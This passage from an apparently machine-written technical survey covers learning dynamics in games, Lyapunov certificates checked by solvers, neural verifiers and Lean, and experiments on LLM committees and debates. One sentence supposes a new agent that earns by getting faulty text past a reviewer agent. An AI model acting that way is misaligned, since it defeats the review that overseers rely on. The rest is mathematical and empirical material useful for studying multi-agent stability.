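This is below 1 when s < 2m/L², so the step is a contraction and, by Banach's theorem, play converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point. The game xy is monotone but not strongly monotone, because the left side is always zero. Adding penalties of 0.05x² and 0.05y² makes m equal to 0.1 and L² equal to 1.01. With s = 0.1 the formula gives 0.9901, the same as for extragradient. In a game whose equilibrium isn't at zero, these penalties would also move the equilibrium.

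Extragradient converges in monotone games that have an equilibrium, with no penalty term added to the payoffs, if its steps are smaller than 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the players' combined gradient. The speed depends on the game and on what the players observe. Optimistic methods converge exponentially when payoffs are bilinear (like xy), the choices lie in a region with flat sides and each player sees its exact gradient, according to *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026). For smooth monotone games in general, the possible gain from deviating from extragradient's last iterate is guaranteed to shrink like 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

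Players often see only the payoff of the action they took, which is called *bandit feedback*. They must keep trying other actions to learn what those would earn, but the last iterate can converge only if they stop. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* achieves a convergence rate of about T^(−1/4) in this setting with high probability, where T is the number of rounds. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that no uncoupled rule can guarantee a mean error that shrinks faster than T^(−1/3) in all two-player zero-sum games, even when each player has only two actions. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds at a rate of T^(−1/3) and 10,000 times as many at T^(−1/4).

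### Computing equilibria and long-run sets

No known algorithm efficiently finds a Nash equilibrium in every game. The problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, and most experts believe that some problems in PPAD can't be solved efficiently. This alone doesn't rule out a learning rule that converges to equilibrium in every game, because each step could be easy to compute even if convergence took exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. They prove this for the rule that moves straight to an equilibrium, since the direction of a single step gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy.

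Biggar and colleagues also prove a consequence of having a rule that leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, with a Lyapunov function as its certificate, if both are efficient to compute. Finding an equilibrium would then be a local search in which each step improves a number, and the complexity class PPAD would equal CLS, a class of problems that such searches can solve. Most experts think CLS is smaller than PPAD, so a claim to have an efficient rule and an efficient certificate for arbitrary games is extraordinary. The general conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues show that the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it, is unlikely to settle it.

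OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, so hardness results that assumed it need to be rechecked. The hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas with n variables, takes exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take only 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) time. The refutation does not affect the theorems on uncoupled rules, recurrence, divergence, chaos and loops, which are unconditional, or those of Biggar and colleagues, which rest on other assumptions.

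It does affect some neighbouring results:

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*: finding a sufficiently accurate approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time | A separate version of the hypothesis for PPAD | Still standing |
| Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*: the same for much cruder approximations, given enough players | The version for PPAD | Still standing |
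| Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium*: approximating the best equilibrium is hard | The refuted hypothesis | No longer supported as stated |

Deng and colleagues explain that the version for PPAD already allows for savings as large as those the new algorithms achieve. Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds based on the refuted hypothesis still hold, in a slightly weaker form, under an older hypothesis. This probably applies to the 2014 result too.

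Agents may never reach an equilibrium, so a designer can ask where they go instead. The game can be drawn as a graph with a node for each combination of pure actions and an arrow for each change by one player that doesn't lower its payoff. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of nodes that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, and that no arrow leaves. Abbadi and colleagues prove that, under follow-the-regularized-leader, no arrow leads from a pure combination inside an asymptotically stable set to one outside it. Any such set that contains a pure combination therefore contains a sink equilibrium. A single point is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

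In the game of three players in a circle, six of the eight combinations form a cycle. In each of them, exactly one player matches the next and is dissatisfied, and when that player switches, another becomes dissatisfied. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) that cycles of this kind attract the *replicator dynamics*, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. The players earn 2 in total on the cycle and would earn a quarter less, 1.5, if they settled at the Nash equilibrium.

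The arrows, which show the changes of strategy each player prefers, don't always determine where learning agents end up. Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game with a set of strategy combinations that no arrow leaves, yet trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the set drift away from it. Two sets of rewards that rank every outcome identically can therefore lead agents to different long-run behavior, which matters to designers who choose reward numbers to express a ranking.

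*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows that a computer can find all sink equilibria in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. For 50 agents with two actions each, that table has about 10¹⁵ rows. If the game is instead described compactly, with each agent's payoff depending only on a few neighbours, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

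### What to state about the game

Proving that a framework makes learning agents converge first requires specifying each agent's payoffs, what it observes, which rule it follows and whether all the agents move at once. What else must be known about the game depends on the claim being proved.

| Claim | What the authors must show |
|---|---|
| Average play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria | Every agent's average regret goes to zero |
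| The agents stop at a pure Nash equilibrium | The game is finite and has a potential, and agents make improving moves one at a time |
| Simultaneous gradient steps converge to the Nash equilibrium | The game is strongly monotone, with known m and L, and the steps are below 2m/L² |
| Extragradient steps converge to a Nash equilibrium | The game is monotone and has an equilibrium, the steps are below 1/L, and every agent uses the method |
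| Follow-the-regularized-leader returns to a point after a small push | The point is a strict Nash equilibrium |

If agents can join or leave, a claim of stability requires showing these facts for every group that could form. A writer and a reviewer who both earn more for a better text may have a potential game. But if a new agent earns by getting faulty text past the reviewer, its interests and the reviewer's are opposed, as in matching pennies.

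Language models that only exchange messages may have no payoff that can be written down. Prompting a model to maximise the group's score doesn't establish that its replies raise that score. Unless someone shows that they do, none of the guarantees in the table applies. A proof of convergence then has to start from a measured rule for how the models respond to one another.

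## Checking a proof by computer

Computers can help find and check a Lyapunov function. One program proposes a function, and another either proves that its value falls in every round or finds a state from which it doesn't.

### From guess to counterexample to proof

Suppose that two agents have errors x and y. In each round, the first agent's error shrinks to 0.3 of its size. The second agent halves its own error but also picks up an effect of the first's:

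x(t+1) = 0.3x(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) − x(t) + (7/18)x(t)².

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule, with added control inputs, in a benchmark of systems to certify. A program could look for a function V = px² + y² that falls in every round when x and y start between −1 and 1 and aren't both zero.

| Candidate V | Counterexample (x, y) | V before | V after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
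| x² + y² | (−1, 0) | 1 | 2.02 |
| 2.5x² + y² | (−1, 1) | 3.5 | 3.79 |
| 4x² + y² | None | | |

The first counterexample rules out every p below about 2.12, so the program tries 2.5. The next one rules out everything below about 2.82, so it tries 4. A solver for polynomial inequalities can then prove that no counterexample is left. The proof is short enough to write down. With c = 1 − 7x/18,

V − V(next) = 0.75(y + 2cx/3)² + (3.64 − 4c²/3)x².

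If x is between −1 and 1, c² is at most 1.93, so the last bracket is at least 1.06 and V falls from every state except (0, 0).

Checking V only on the square wouldn't prove that every start in the square converges. The state (−1, 1), for example, moves to (−0.3, 1.89), which is outside the square, where nobody has checked V. The check would prove convergence only for starts with V < 1, because those states all lie inside the square and V can't rise. The formula, however, holds for every y, and the size of x never grows, so all starts with x between −1 and 1 converge.

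### Sums of squares

When the dynamics are polynomials, *sum-of-squares programming* can find the coefficients of V without guessing. A sum of squares of polynomials can't be negative, so the program looks for coefficients that make both V and its drop sums of squares. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz, where z lists products of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of Q, and standard software solves these problems well when Q is small. If the drop only has to be positive for x between −1 and 1, the program first subtracts (1 − x²) times another sum of squares from the drop.

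The matrix Q grows quickly with the number of state variables. If the drop has degree 6, Q has 10 rows for two variables, 286 for ten and 23,426 for fifty. Some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not prove that the drop is ever negative. A successful search must also be checked, because the software works with rounded numbers. When Cao and colleagues rechecked seven certificates from a sum-of-squares method under exact conditions, only three passed.

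### Neural networks as Lyapunov functions

A neural network can represent functions that no low-degree polynomial can. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a network as V together with a controller. The solver dReal searched for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions, and training continued on those states until dReal found none. dReal can handle functions such as sines, but it checks for violations only to within a tolerance. If it reports that no counterexample exists, that is a proof, but a counterexample it does report may meet only a slightly loosened definition of a violation.

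Newer work often uses a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which bounds functions instead of searching for single states. It takes a box of states and computes a linear function that lies below the drop in V everywhere in the box. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, so the minimum is quick to compute. If it is positive, the whole box passes. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box into smaller ones, where linear bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that this method was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify.

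V doesn't fall at the target, so no box that contains the target, however small, can pass a strict test. The 2025 method leaves out a small region around the target, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also excludes a region. The proof then shows that trajectories reach the excluded region, but convergence to the target needs a separate argument.

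Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, use a tolerance instead. In a condition they describe as simplified, V may rise by anything less than a small ε. On its own this is too weak, since a system in which V rises by ε/2 every round, forever, would pass. Their sample code checks a stronger condition:

V(next) < 0.9V + 0.000001.

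If the state never leaves the checked region, the formula for contraction with error implies that V ends up at no more than about 0.00001, which is practical stability with a small residue.

Most of the systems are still small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov task for a drone that flies in a vertical plane and has six state variables. A small neural network replaces the drone's equations, so a proof covers that network, not the drone itself. Of the 233 test problems that Cao and colleagues collected from earlier work, 29 had five or more state variables, and only 7 of those were left after they removed duplicates, close variants and systems padded with variables that don't interact. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability the central obstacle for systems with neural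 controllers.

Part of the reason is that the number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two variables and 10⁵⁰ for fifty. Verifiers cut only where they have to, but a single certificate for fifty interacting agents is still infeasible unless it uses the structure of the group.

### Certificates for networks of agents

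Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each agent i its own function Vᵢ, which depends only on that agent's state. One round must satisfy

Vᵢ(next) ≤ γᵢ₁V₁ + γᵢ₂V₂ + … + ψ|dᵢ|,

where dᵢ is the disturbance on agent i, and the gain γᵢⱼ is zero unless j is i itself or one of its neighbours. For every agent, the gains must add up to at most some a < 1. If V is the largest of the Vᵢ and D the largest disturbance, then

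V(t+1) ≤ aV(t) + ψD,

and V eventually falls below any number greater than ψD/(1 − a). The number of agents doesn't appear in this bound, so errors can't build up along a line of agents. The earlier line with factors 0.5 and 0.6 fails the test because they add up to 1.1, although it passed the eigenvalue test.

Each inequality involves one agent and its neighbours, so the verifier can check it separately. Training adjusts the gains and the functions together, and counterexamples go back into the training data. Agents with the same dynamics and surroundings can share a certificate. For a line of 50 vehicles, training and verification took about 18 minutes with shared certificates, but hit the four-hour limit without them. In a simulation with a large, slow disturbance, the original controller amplified speed errors by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next, while the retrained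 controller kept the factor just below 1.

### Proof assistants

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks complete mathematical proofs. In Lean, every statement is a type, just as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the object has that type. People, search programs and language models can all write proofs, and they don't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap.

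Doll and Shames published a Lean library for control theory in July 2026. It was, to their knowledge, the first formalisation of stability theory in Lean, though others had already proved LaSalle's principle in Rocq and a small-gain theorem in Isabelle, two other proof assistants. Their Lyapunov theorem concerns a set K of target states and a function V with four properties:

1. V is continuous.
2. V is never negative, and is zero exactly on K.
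3. V never rises along a trajectory.
4. For some δ > 0, the set of states where V ≤ δ is compact.

The conclusion is that K is Lyapunov stable. K can be a single point or a set, and the system can run in rounds or in continuous time. For the averaging agents, K could be the states of agreement and V the gap between the highest and lowest numbers. The theorem applies if the numbers have to lie between 0 and 100, but not if they can be any size, because the set of states with a small gap is then unbounded and the fourth property fails.

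The small-gain theorem applies to two finite-gain stable systems connected in a loop. If the product of their gains is below 1, the signals in the loop are at most an explicit multiple of the outside inputs, plus a constant.

Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet contain the theorems that guarantee a differential equation has a solution for all time. Doll and Shames therefore say that a gap-free proof that an equilibrium of a differential equation is stable isn't possible yet. Agents that act in rounds avoid this problem, since applying a rule again always gives a next state.

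Machine-checked convergence proofs also exist for reinforcement learning. In *CertRL* (2021), Koundinya Vajjha and colleagues proved the convergence of value iteration and policy iteration, two methods for computing a good policy in a known environment. Value iteration is a contraction whose factor is the discount γ, so much of the proof follows from Banach's theorem. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), Shangtong Zhang used Lean to prove almost sure convergence for Q-learning and for a form of temporal-difference learning, with the Markovian noise of a single continuous run. These theorems cover one learner in an environment whose rules don't change. They don't extend to agents that learn against one another, for which the corresponding statements are often false.

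### Language models that propose certificates

Cao and colleagues combined these tools in October 2026. In their system, LLM2Cert, the language model GPT-5.6 proposes a formula for V and, where needed, a controller. A quick test on random states rejects bad candidates. The remaining conditions go to solvers, which have 30 seconds for each, or to Lean, where the model has up to six attempts at a proof within 15 minutes. Any condition that the solvers do not settle also goes to Lean. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model, which can propose up to five candidates.

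In one two-variable example, solvers proved three of the four conditions but timed out after 30 seconds on the last, which contained a cosine. The model's first two Lean proofs failed because one used the wrong name for a known lemma and the other applied a lemma incorrectly. Lean accepted the third proof.

The benchmark has 80 systems from the literature, 11 extended versions of such systems and 14 new ones with five to ten state variables.

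| Version | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal without feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Feedback, solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Feedback, Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Feedback, solvers and Lean | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The first row counts the full system's successes that needed no feedback, so those runs could use both solvers and Lean. Solvers and Lean have different strengths. Given the 81 successful certificates and 15 minutes per condition, solvers alone confirmed all 41 for polynomial systems, usually within seconds, but only 18 of the 40 others. Detailed error messages also helped the model repair Lean proofs. Of 26 failed proofs, it repaired 21 when it received an organised account of the error and 1 when it learned only that the proof had failed.

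Between them, five older methods could handle 51 of the systems. They certified 19 of these under their own conditions, which often leave out a region around the target or allow a tolerance. Only 11 of those certificates passed an exact check, while LLM2Cert certified 40 of the 51.

Of the 24 failures, ten happened because a Lean attempt or the whole run ran out of time, and six because the run produced no usable candidate before the 40-minute deadline. The failures don't show that the systems are unstable, or even that they are hard. LLM2Cert solved 21 of the 26 tasks that ask for proof of stability. The overall success rate also covers other tasks, including 54 of the 105 that ask for proof that a system avoids unsafe states. All the systems are deterministic, and their equations are given.

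### What the checker leaves to people

Successful LLM2Cert runs took about eight minutes on average. When proofs are this quick to produce, most of the work is deciding what to prove. LLM2Cert doesn't let the model change the statement, and it rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms. But someone still has to read the statement and judge whether it describes the intended system.

Doll and Shames warn that Lean checks theorems but can't guarantee that the definitions are faithful, and that a slight change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable. For example, Lyapunov stability requires a margin δ for every tolerance ε. If someone writes "for some ε" instead, the earlier score that doubles each round until the software clips it at 100 counts as "stable" at 0, because it always stays within 101 of 0. Lean would accept a proof of this. One safeguard is to prove that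 a new definition agrees with a familiar one, as Doll and Shames do for their abstract definition of stability and the textbook version.

A theorem can also be true but not cover the case it was meant for. Zhou and colleagues want to transfer certificates from small networks to large ones. Their theorem requires a map from the new network to the old one that never sends two agents to the same agent, so the new network can't have more agents than the old. The proof uses this condition only within each agent's neighbourhood. Under that weaker condition, a ring of 50 identical agents can take its certificate from a ring of five, with ten agents mapped to each of the five. A proof checker wouldn't have flagged the problem, because the theorem is correct as stated.

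A theorem's hypotheses must also be checked for consistency. If they contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, including false ones, and Lean will still accept the proof. A *witness*, a concrete system that meets all the hypotheses at once, shows that they are consistent.

The 2025 method for vehicle lines would have benefited from one. Because the true dynamics are often unknown, Zhou and colleagues train a neural network to imitate them and verify the imitation. To allow for its errors, their theorem demands a margin δ > 0:

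Vᵢ(next) ≤ γᵢ₁V₁ + γᵢ₂V₂ + … + ψ|dᵢ| − δ.

When every agent is at its equilibrium and there is no disturbance, the right side equals −δ, but the left side can't be negative, so no function meets the condition there. Runs that ended with a verified certificate must have checked a weaker condition, for instance one that leaves out a region around the equilibrium. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026), a follow-up that adds collision avoidance, subtracts a similar margin, so its condition can't be met at the equilibrium either.

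The theorem can be saved by asking for less. Verify the imitation without the margin, and let δ be the most that its errors can add to any Vᵢ. For the true network,

V(t+1) ≤ aV(t) + ψD + δ,

so V eventually falls below any number greater than (ψD + δ)/(1 − a). With a = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and no disturbance, that limit is 0.1. This is practical stability, for any number of agents, as long as they stay in the region where the imitation is accurate. The value of δ also depends on how quickly the true dynamics can change between the states where someone compared them with the imitation. Zhou and colleagues assume that physics provides a limit on this. For language models there is no obvious equivalent.

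A witness has to be a system of the kind the theorem is meant for, since Eslami and Yu's conflicting hypotheses all hold if every adapting parameter is zero. It should also be a system that can run, because the small-gain theorem in Lean doesn't require the loop to have a solution. Suppose a signal u must satisfy u = 1 + g(u), where g(u) is u/2 for u < 2 and 0 otherwise. The gain is 0.5 and the theorem correctly bounds every solution, but no solution exists, because assuming u < 2 gives u = 2 and assuming u ≥ 2 gives u = 1.

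### Why there is no general test

For some classes of systems, no program can decide, for every rule, whether it is stable. One example is the class of systems in which a supervisor can switch in any order between two linear rules, each represented by a matrix. In 2000, Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved that no program can decide, for every pair of matrices, whether all their products stay bounded.

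Many individual pairs are still easy to check. If errors die out under every order of switching, then for some k, every product of k matrices shrinks all vectors, so a program that tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a proof. If errors don't die out under some order, the search never ends, and in general the program can't determine whether continuing would produce a proof.

Other questions are decidable but hard. Amir Ali Ahmadi proved in 2012 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a system of cubic polynomial differential equations is asymptotically stable. An efficient method for all such systems would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't affect this result, because Ahmadi's proof translates hard problems into questions about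 stability without using the hypothesis. The new algorithms for 3-SAT don't run in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP remains open.

A sum-of-squares program would also fail at every degree on the two earlier systems that are globally stable but have no polynomial Lyapunov function. A language model can propose the logarithm or exponential that works for them.

A general test would have to give the right answer for every system, including those that mathematicians construct to encode hard problems. Designers have an easier task because they choose the system. They need only a checker that never accepts an unstable rule, and they can discard any rule without a certificate. This rejects some stable designs, but a designer can usually change a rejected rule until it can be proved stable. For a group of agents, that might mean limiting how strongly each agent reacts to the others, so that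 its gains add up to at most 0.9 however many agents join.

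## What tests on running systems can show

A proof covers a written rule, and only tests can show whether the running agents follow it. Every test has a limited number of runs, each of limited length.

### What a finite record leaves open

If measurements vary by 5% from run to run, a few 20-round runs aren't enough to distinguish a system whose error grows by 0.1% a round from one whose error shrinks by 0.1% a round, because each error changes by only 2% in 20 rounds. Yet the first system is unstable, with an error that grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 rounds, while the second is exponentially stable. Itkin's delay experiments, with 22 recorded states, had a similar problem.

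A single run can disprove some claims. For example, one run that costs $101 disproves the claim that a group of agents never spends more than $100. But no finite record can disprove the claim that the agents eventually converge, since they might still do so later. A claim of convergence becomes testable once it includes a rate, such as "the gap halves at least every ten rounds".

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is because n runs that each fail with probability p all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 300 clean runs the limit is 1%, which would mean ten failures a day in a system that runs 1,000 times a day. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%. These figures hold only if the runs are independent, so twenty reruns of a deterministic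 program on the same input count as one run. The tests must also take place under the conditions in which the system will operate.

Gains and contraction factors are harder to test than failure rates. They are maxima over all states, so the largest expansion seen in sampled pairs is only a lower limit on the true value, and it can be far too low. Suppose that an agent's answer rises by 0.5 for every unit its input rises, except that between 70 and 71 it rises by 5. The answers to inputs 70.2 and 70.4 are then five times as far apart as the inputs. But if someone draws pairs of inputs at random between 0 and 100, fewer than one pair in a hundred moves apart, and a test of 100 pairs has a 44% chance of including no such pair. When the agent's answers are partly random, even the lower limit is uncertain, because noise can make the answers in a pair differ more than the agent's underlying rule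 would.

### Probabilistic guarantees from samples

With extra assumptions, samples can support a guarantee about untested states. Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues showed this in *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (2018) for systems that switch between several unknown linear rules in any order.

1. Draw a starting state at random from all states of length 1, let the system run for one round and record the result. Repeat this N times. Nobody needs to know which rule was active.
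2. Find the weighted length that gives the smallest worst-case growth factor over the sampled rounds. Call this factor γ.
3. Bound the share of all combinations of state and rule, sampled or not, in which the weighted length grows by more than γ.

The third step uses the *scenario approach*, an optimization method. It picks the best solution for a random sample of constraints, then bounds the share of unseen constraints that this solution violates. The bound depends on the number of samples and on how many weights the second step could adjust. With 5,820 samples, four state variables and 95% confidence, the share is at most about 0.3%.

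A small share of violations doesn't imply stability. Suppose that each round multiplies x by 0.14 and y by 1.001, a milder version of an example that Kenanian and colleagues give. The ordinary length of (x, y) shrinks in 97% of directions. But every trajectory that starts with a nonzero y eventually enters the remaining 3% and then grows without limit.

In a linear system, the tested states limit what can happen at untested ones. If a state lies in a gap between two tested directions, a slightly shortened copy of it is a weighted average of states at the edges of the gap. A linear rule sends that average to the same weighted average of their next states. Correcting for the shortening raises γ. In the example, γ rises from 1 to about 1.001, so the method correctly does not certify the system. An untested gap covering 10% of directions raises γ by only about 1% in two dimensions but more than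 quadruples it in fifty, so large systems need far more samples.

Kenanian and colleagues tested the method on a system with four state variables and six rules, whose true long-run growth factor was about 0.918 per round. The upper bound first fell below 1 at 5,820 samples. The bound was correct in 99.2% of 10,000 randomly generated cases, above the guaranteed 95%. The samples also give a lower bound that holds with certainty, which is γ/2 for four state variables and single rounds, so the system is unstable if γ is above 2 even for the best weighted length.

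The guarantee assumes linear rules, a known limit on their number and exact measurements. It also assumes independent random samples in which every rule has a known minimum chance of appearing. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) relaxed the requirement of exact measurements. It tested two methods on a consensus problem with five state variables and a network that switched between three unknown layouts. One method looked for a certificate directly in the data and needed about 2,200 samples to certify stability at 95% confidence. The other used half of the data to fit a model and the other half to bound the model's errors, and needed about 800 samples.

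When one measurement in 250 could contain a very large error, only the second method still worked, because its fitting step discards the samples that fit worst. Discarding them makes sense when the errors come from a faulty sensor. But if the odd value is something a language model actually wrote and other agents read, it is part of the system's dynamics, and discarding it may remove the event the test is meant to find.

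The first part of the argument doesn't need linearity, so it also applies to language models. Independent samples can show, for example, that a proposed Lyapunov function falls in at least 99% of situations like those sampled. The second part fails because, without linearity, nothing limits what happens in the other 1%, and a conversation may lead directly to those situations. Testing whole runs avoids this problem, at least for runs of the tested length.

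### Committees that read a reworded question

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested whether groups of language models respond only slightly to small changes. Each committee had five agents and deliberated for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, and each had three policy options. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's current preferences and up to 15 earlier arguments. It then wrote an argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option.

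The first experiment removed all randomness. The agents were copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, run on a single graphics processor with settings that made repeat runs identical. Shimao and colleagues gave the committees 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings and nine changes of formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. The committees' preferences still moved apart over the rounds, and the final decision often changed. In the most fragile scenarios, even the most common decision could come from fewer than half of the versions. A fragility score of 0.60, for instance, means that only 40% of the versions led to that decision.

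In the second experiment, Shimao and colleagues used commercial models through the providers' interfaces. They repeated each run about 20 times with the same input at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's choice of words least random, and the runs still differed.

To measure the separation, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each run and computed the average distance D(t) between runs after round t. Their *divergence index* is the slope of the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. If D(t) grows exponentially, an index of 0.05 means about 5% a round. These are the values for one health scenario with the commercial models:

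| Committee | Divergence index | Rounds for the distance to double at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 13 |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 13 |

Assigning roles and mixing models each raised the index, but using both gave a lower index than mixing models alone. In this scenario, removing the chair, who summarises the discussion, reduced the index more than removing any other role. Letting agents read only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 also lowered the index in all four scenarios tested, and letting them read only the last one lowered it in both scenarios where Shimao and colleagues tried it. Differences therefore seem to grow partly because agents keep reusing old arguments.

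Shimao and colleagues caution that the index is an operational measure and not a proof of chaos. The index can also be positive without any amplification. If every round adds an independent error of the same typical size, and nothing enlarges or corrects earlier errors, the distance between runs grows like √t. Fitting the same line to rounds 3 to 20 then gives an index of 0.051, which is close to two of the four values in the table. If the runs drift apart at constant speed, the index is 0.102, which is above all four.

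The experiment without randomness is ambiguous for a different reason. The agents reread the scenario in every round, so rewording it changes the input throughout the run as well as the starting point. A lasting change in input can separate runs even under a stable rule, such as x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.2a. Two runs that start at the same number with slightly different values of a move apart until each is near its own a, and the index for rounds 3 to 20 is 0.032. A cleaner test would use the reworded text in the first round only and the original text afterwards. If the runs still moved apart, the committee itself would be enlarging the difference.

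Harmless rewordings changed the decision, and they often changed it less when the same agents judged once without deliberating. This finding doesn't depend on the index. A reader can't tell from a single coherent transcript whether a change as small as a comma would have reversed the recommendation.

### Where open-ended conversations settle

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied conversations with no decision to reach. Pairs drawn from seven language models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model in favour and the other against. Some pairs were two copies of the same model. Ko and Geiping converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic.

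Conversations between copies of the same model ended in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like" and relate them to earlier observations, including a report by Anthropic that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to symbols with almost no words. In another study they cite, repeated paraphrasing ended up alternating between two texts, much as the two agents keep swapping 20 and 80.

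Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation is weak. For each model, it takes the average squared distance between that model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then divides it by the spread of the first model's endpoints. The average squared distance between two clouds of points equals the sum of both spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can't be below 1, and two models with identical clouds of endpoints would score 2. Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as separation. The eight scores in their table are all between 1.50 and 4.08, and four are below 2.

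Repeated runs are better evidence. Selected conversations ended in similar regions across three random seeds, and the models also diverged from each other when neither agent had a position to defend. But a mathematical attractor must draw trajectories back after a disturbance, and Ko and Geiping didn't disturb the conversations. They used the last recorded response as the endpoint.

When two different models talked, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. The figure varied from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints and GPT-4.1 nano about 67%, so simple averaging is a poor model of such pairs.

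Several models softened their positions during the debate, but Grok kept an extreme position even where its responses came to resemble the other side's. A test that measured only the distance between texts would therefore record convergence between agents that still disagree.

### Agreement on a bias

A group can pass every test of convergence because all its agents adopt the same mistake. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten copies of GPT-4.1 nano recommend investments. In another task, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better. The agents saw one another's responses and revised their own over seven rounds. At low temperatures, small initial preferences turned into a shared bias within one or two rounds. The investment agents concentrated on US stocks, and the judges favoured answers from their own model. Higher temperatures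 made both groups less biased and improved their results.

Okawa explains this with a model from the physics of magnets. Let m be the average choice between two options, from −1 if all agents choose the first to 1 if all choose the second. With the separate bias terms combined into one number h, the rule is

m(t+1) = tanh[(λz·m(t) + h)/T].

The function tanh is S-shaped and stays between −1 and 1. Each agent hears z others, λ measures how strongly it conforms to them, and T is the temperature. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if K = λz/T is below 1, the rule is a contraction with factor K and has a single equilibrium. If K is above 1, the rule can have two stable equilibria.

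If h/T is 0.05, an agent on its own chooses the second option 52.5% of the time. With K = 0.5, the share of the group choosing that option settles at 55%. With K = 1.5, it settles at 94%, unless the group starts close enough to a second equilibrium, in which about 92% choose the first option, and stays there. Both of these equilibria are asymptotically stable, and neither depends on which option is better.

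Okawa found a gradual change rather than a sharp threshold in groups of 3 to 10 agents, as the theory predicts for groups that small. The experiments covered 11 models and two artificial tasks without correct answers, such as assigning duties to Jane or John. When Okawa fitted the equation to these debates, λ was negative for the GPT models, which means that their agents tended to move away from the majority. The proposed mechanism requires conformity, so it probably doesn't explain shared biases in groups of those models.

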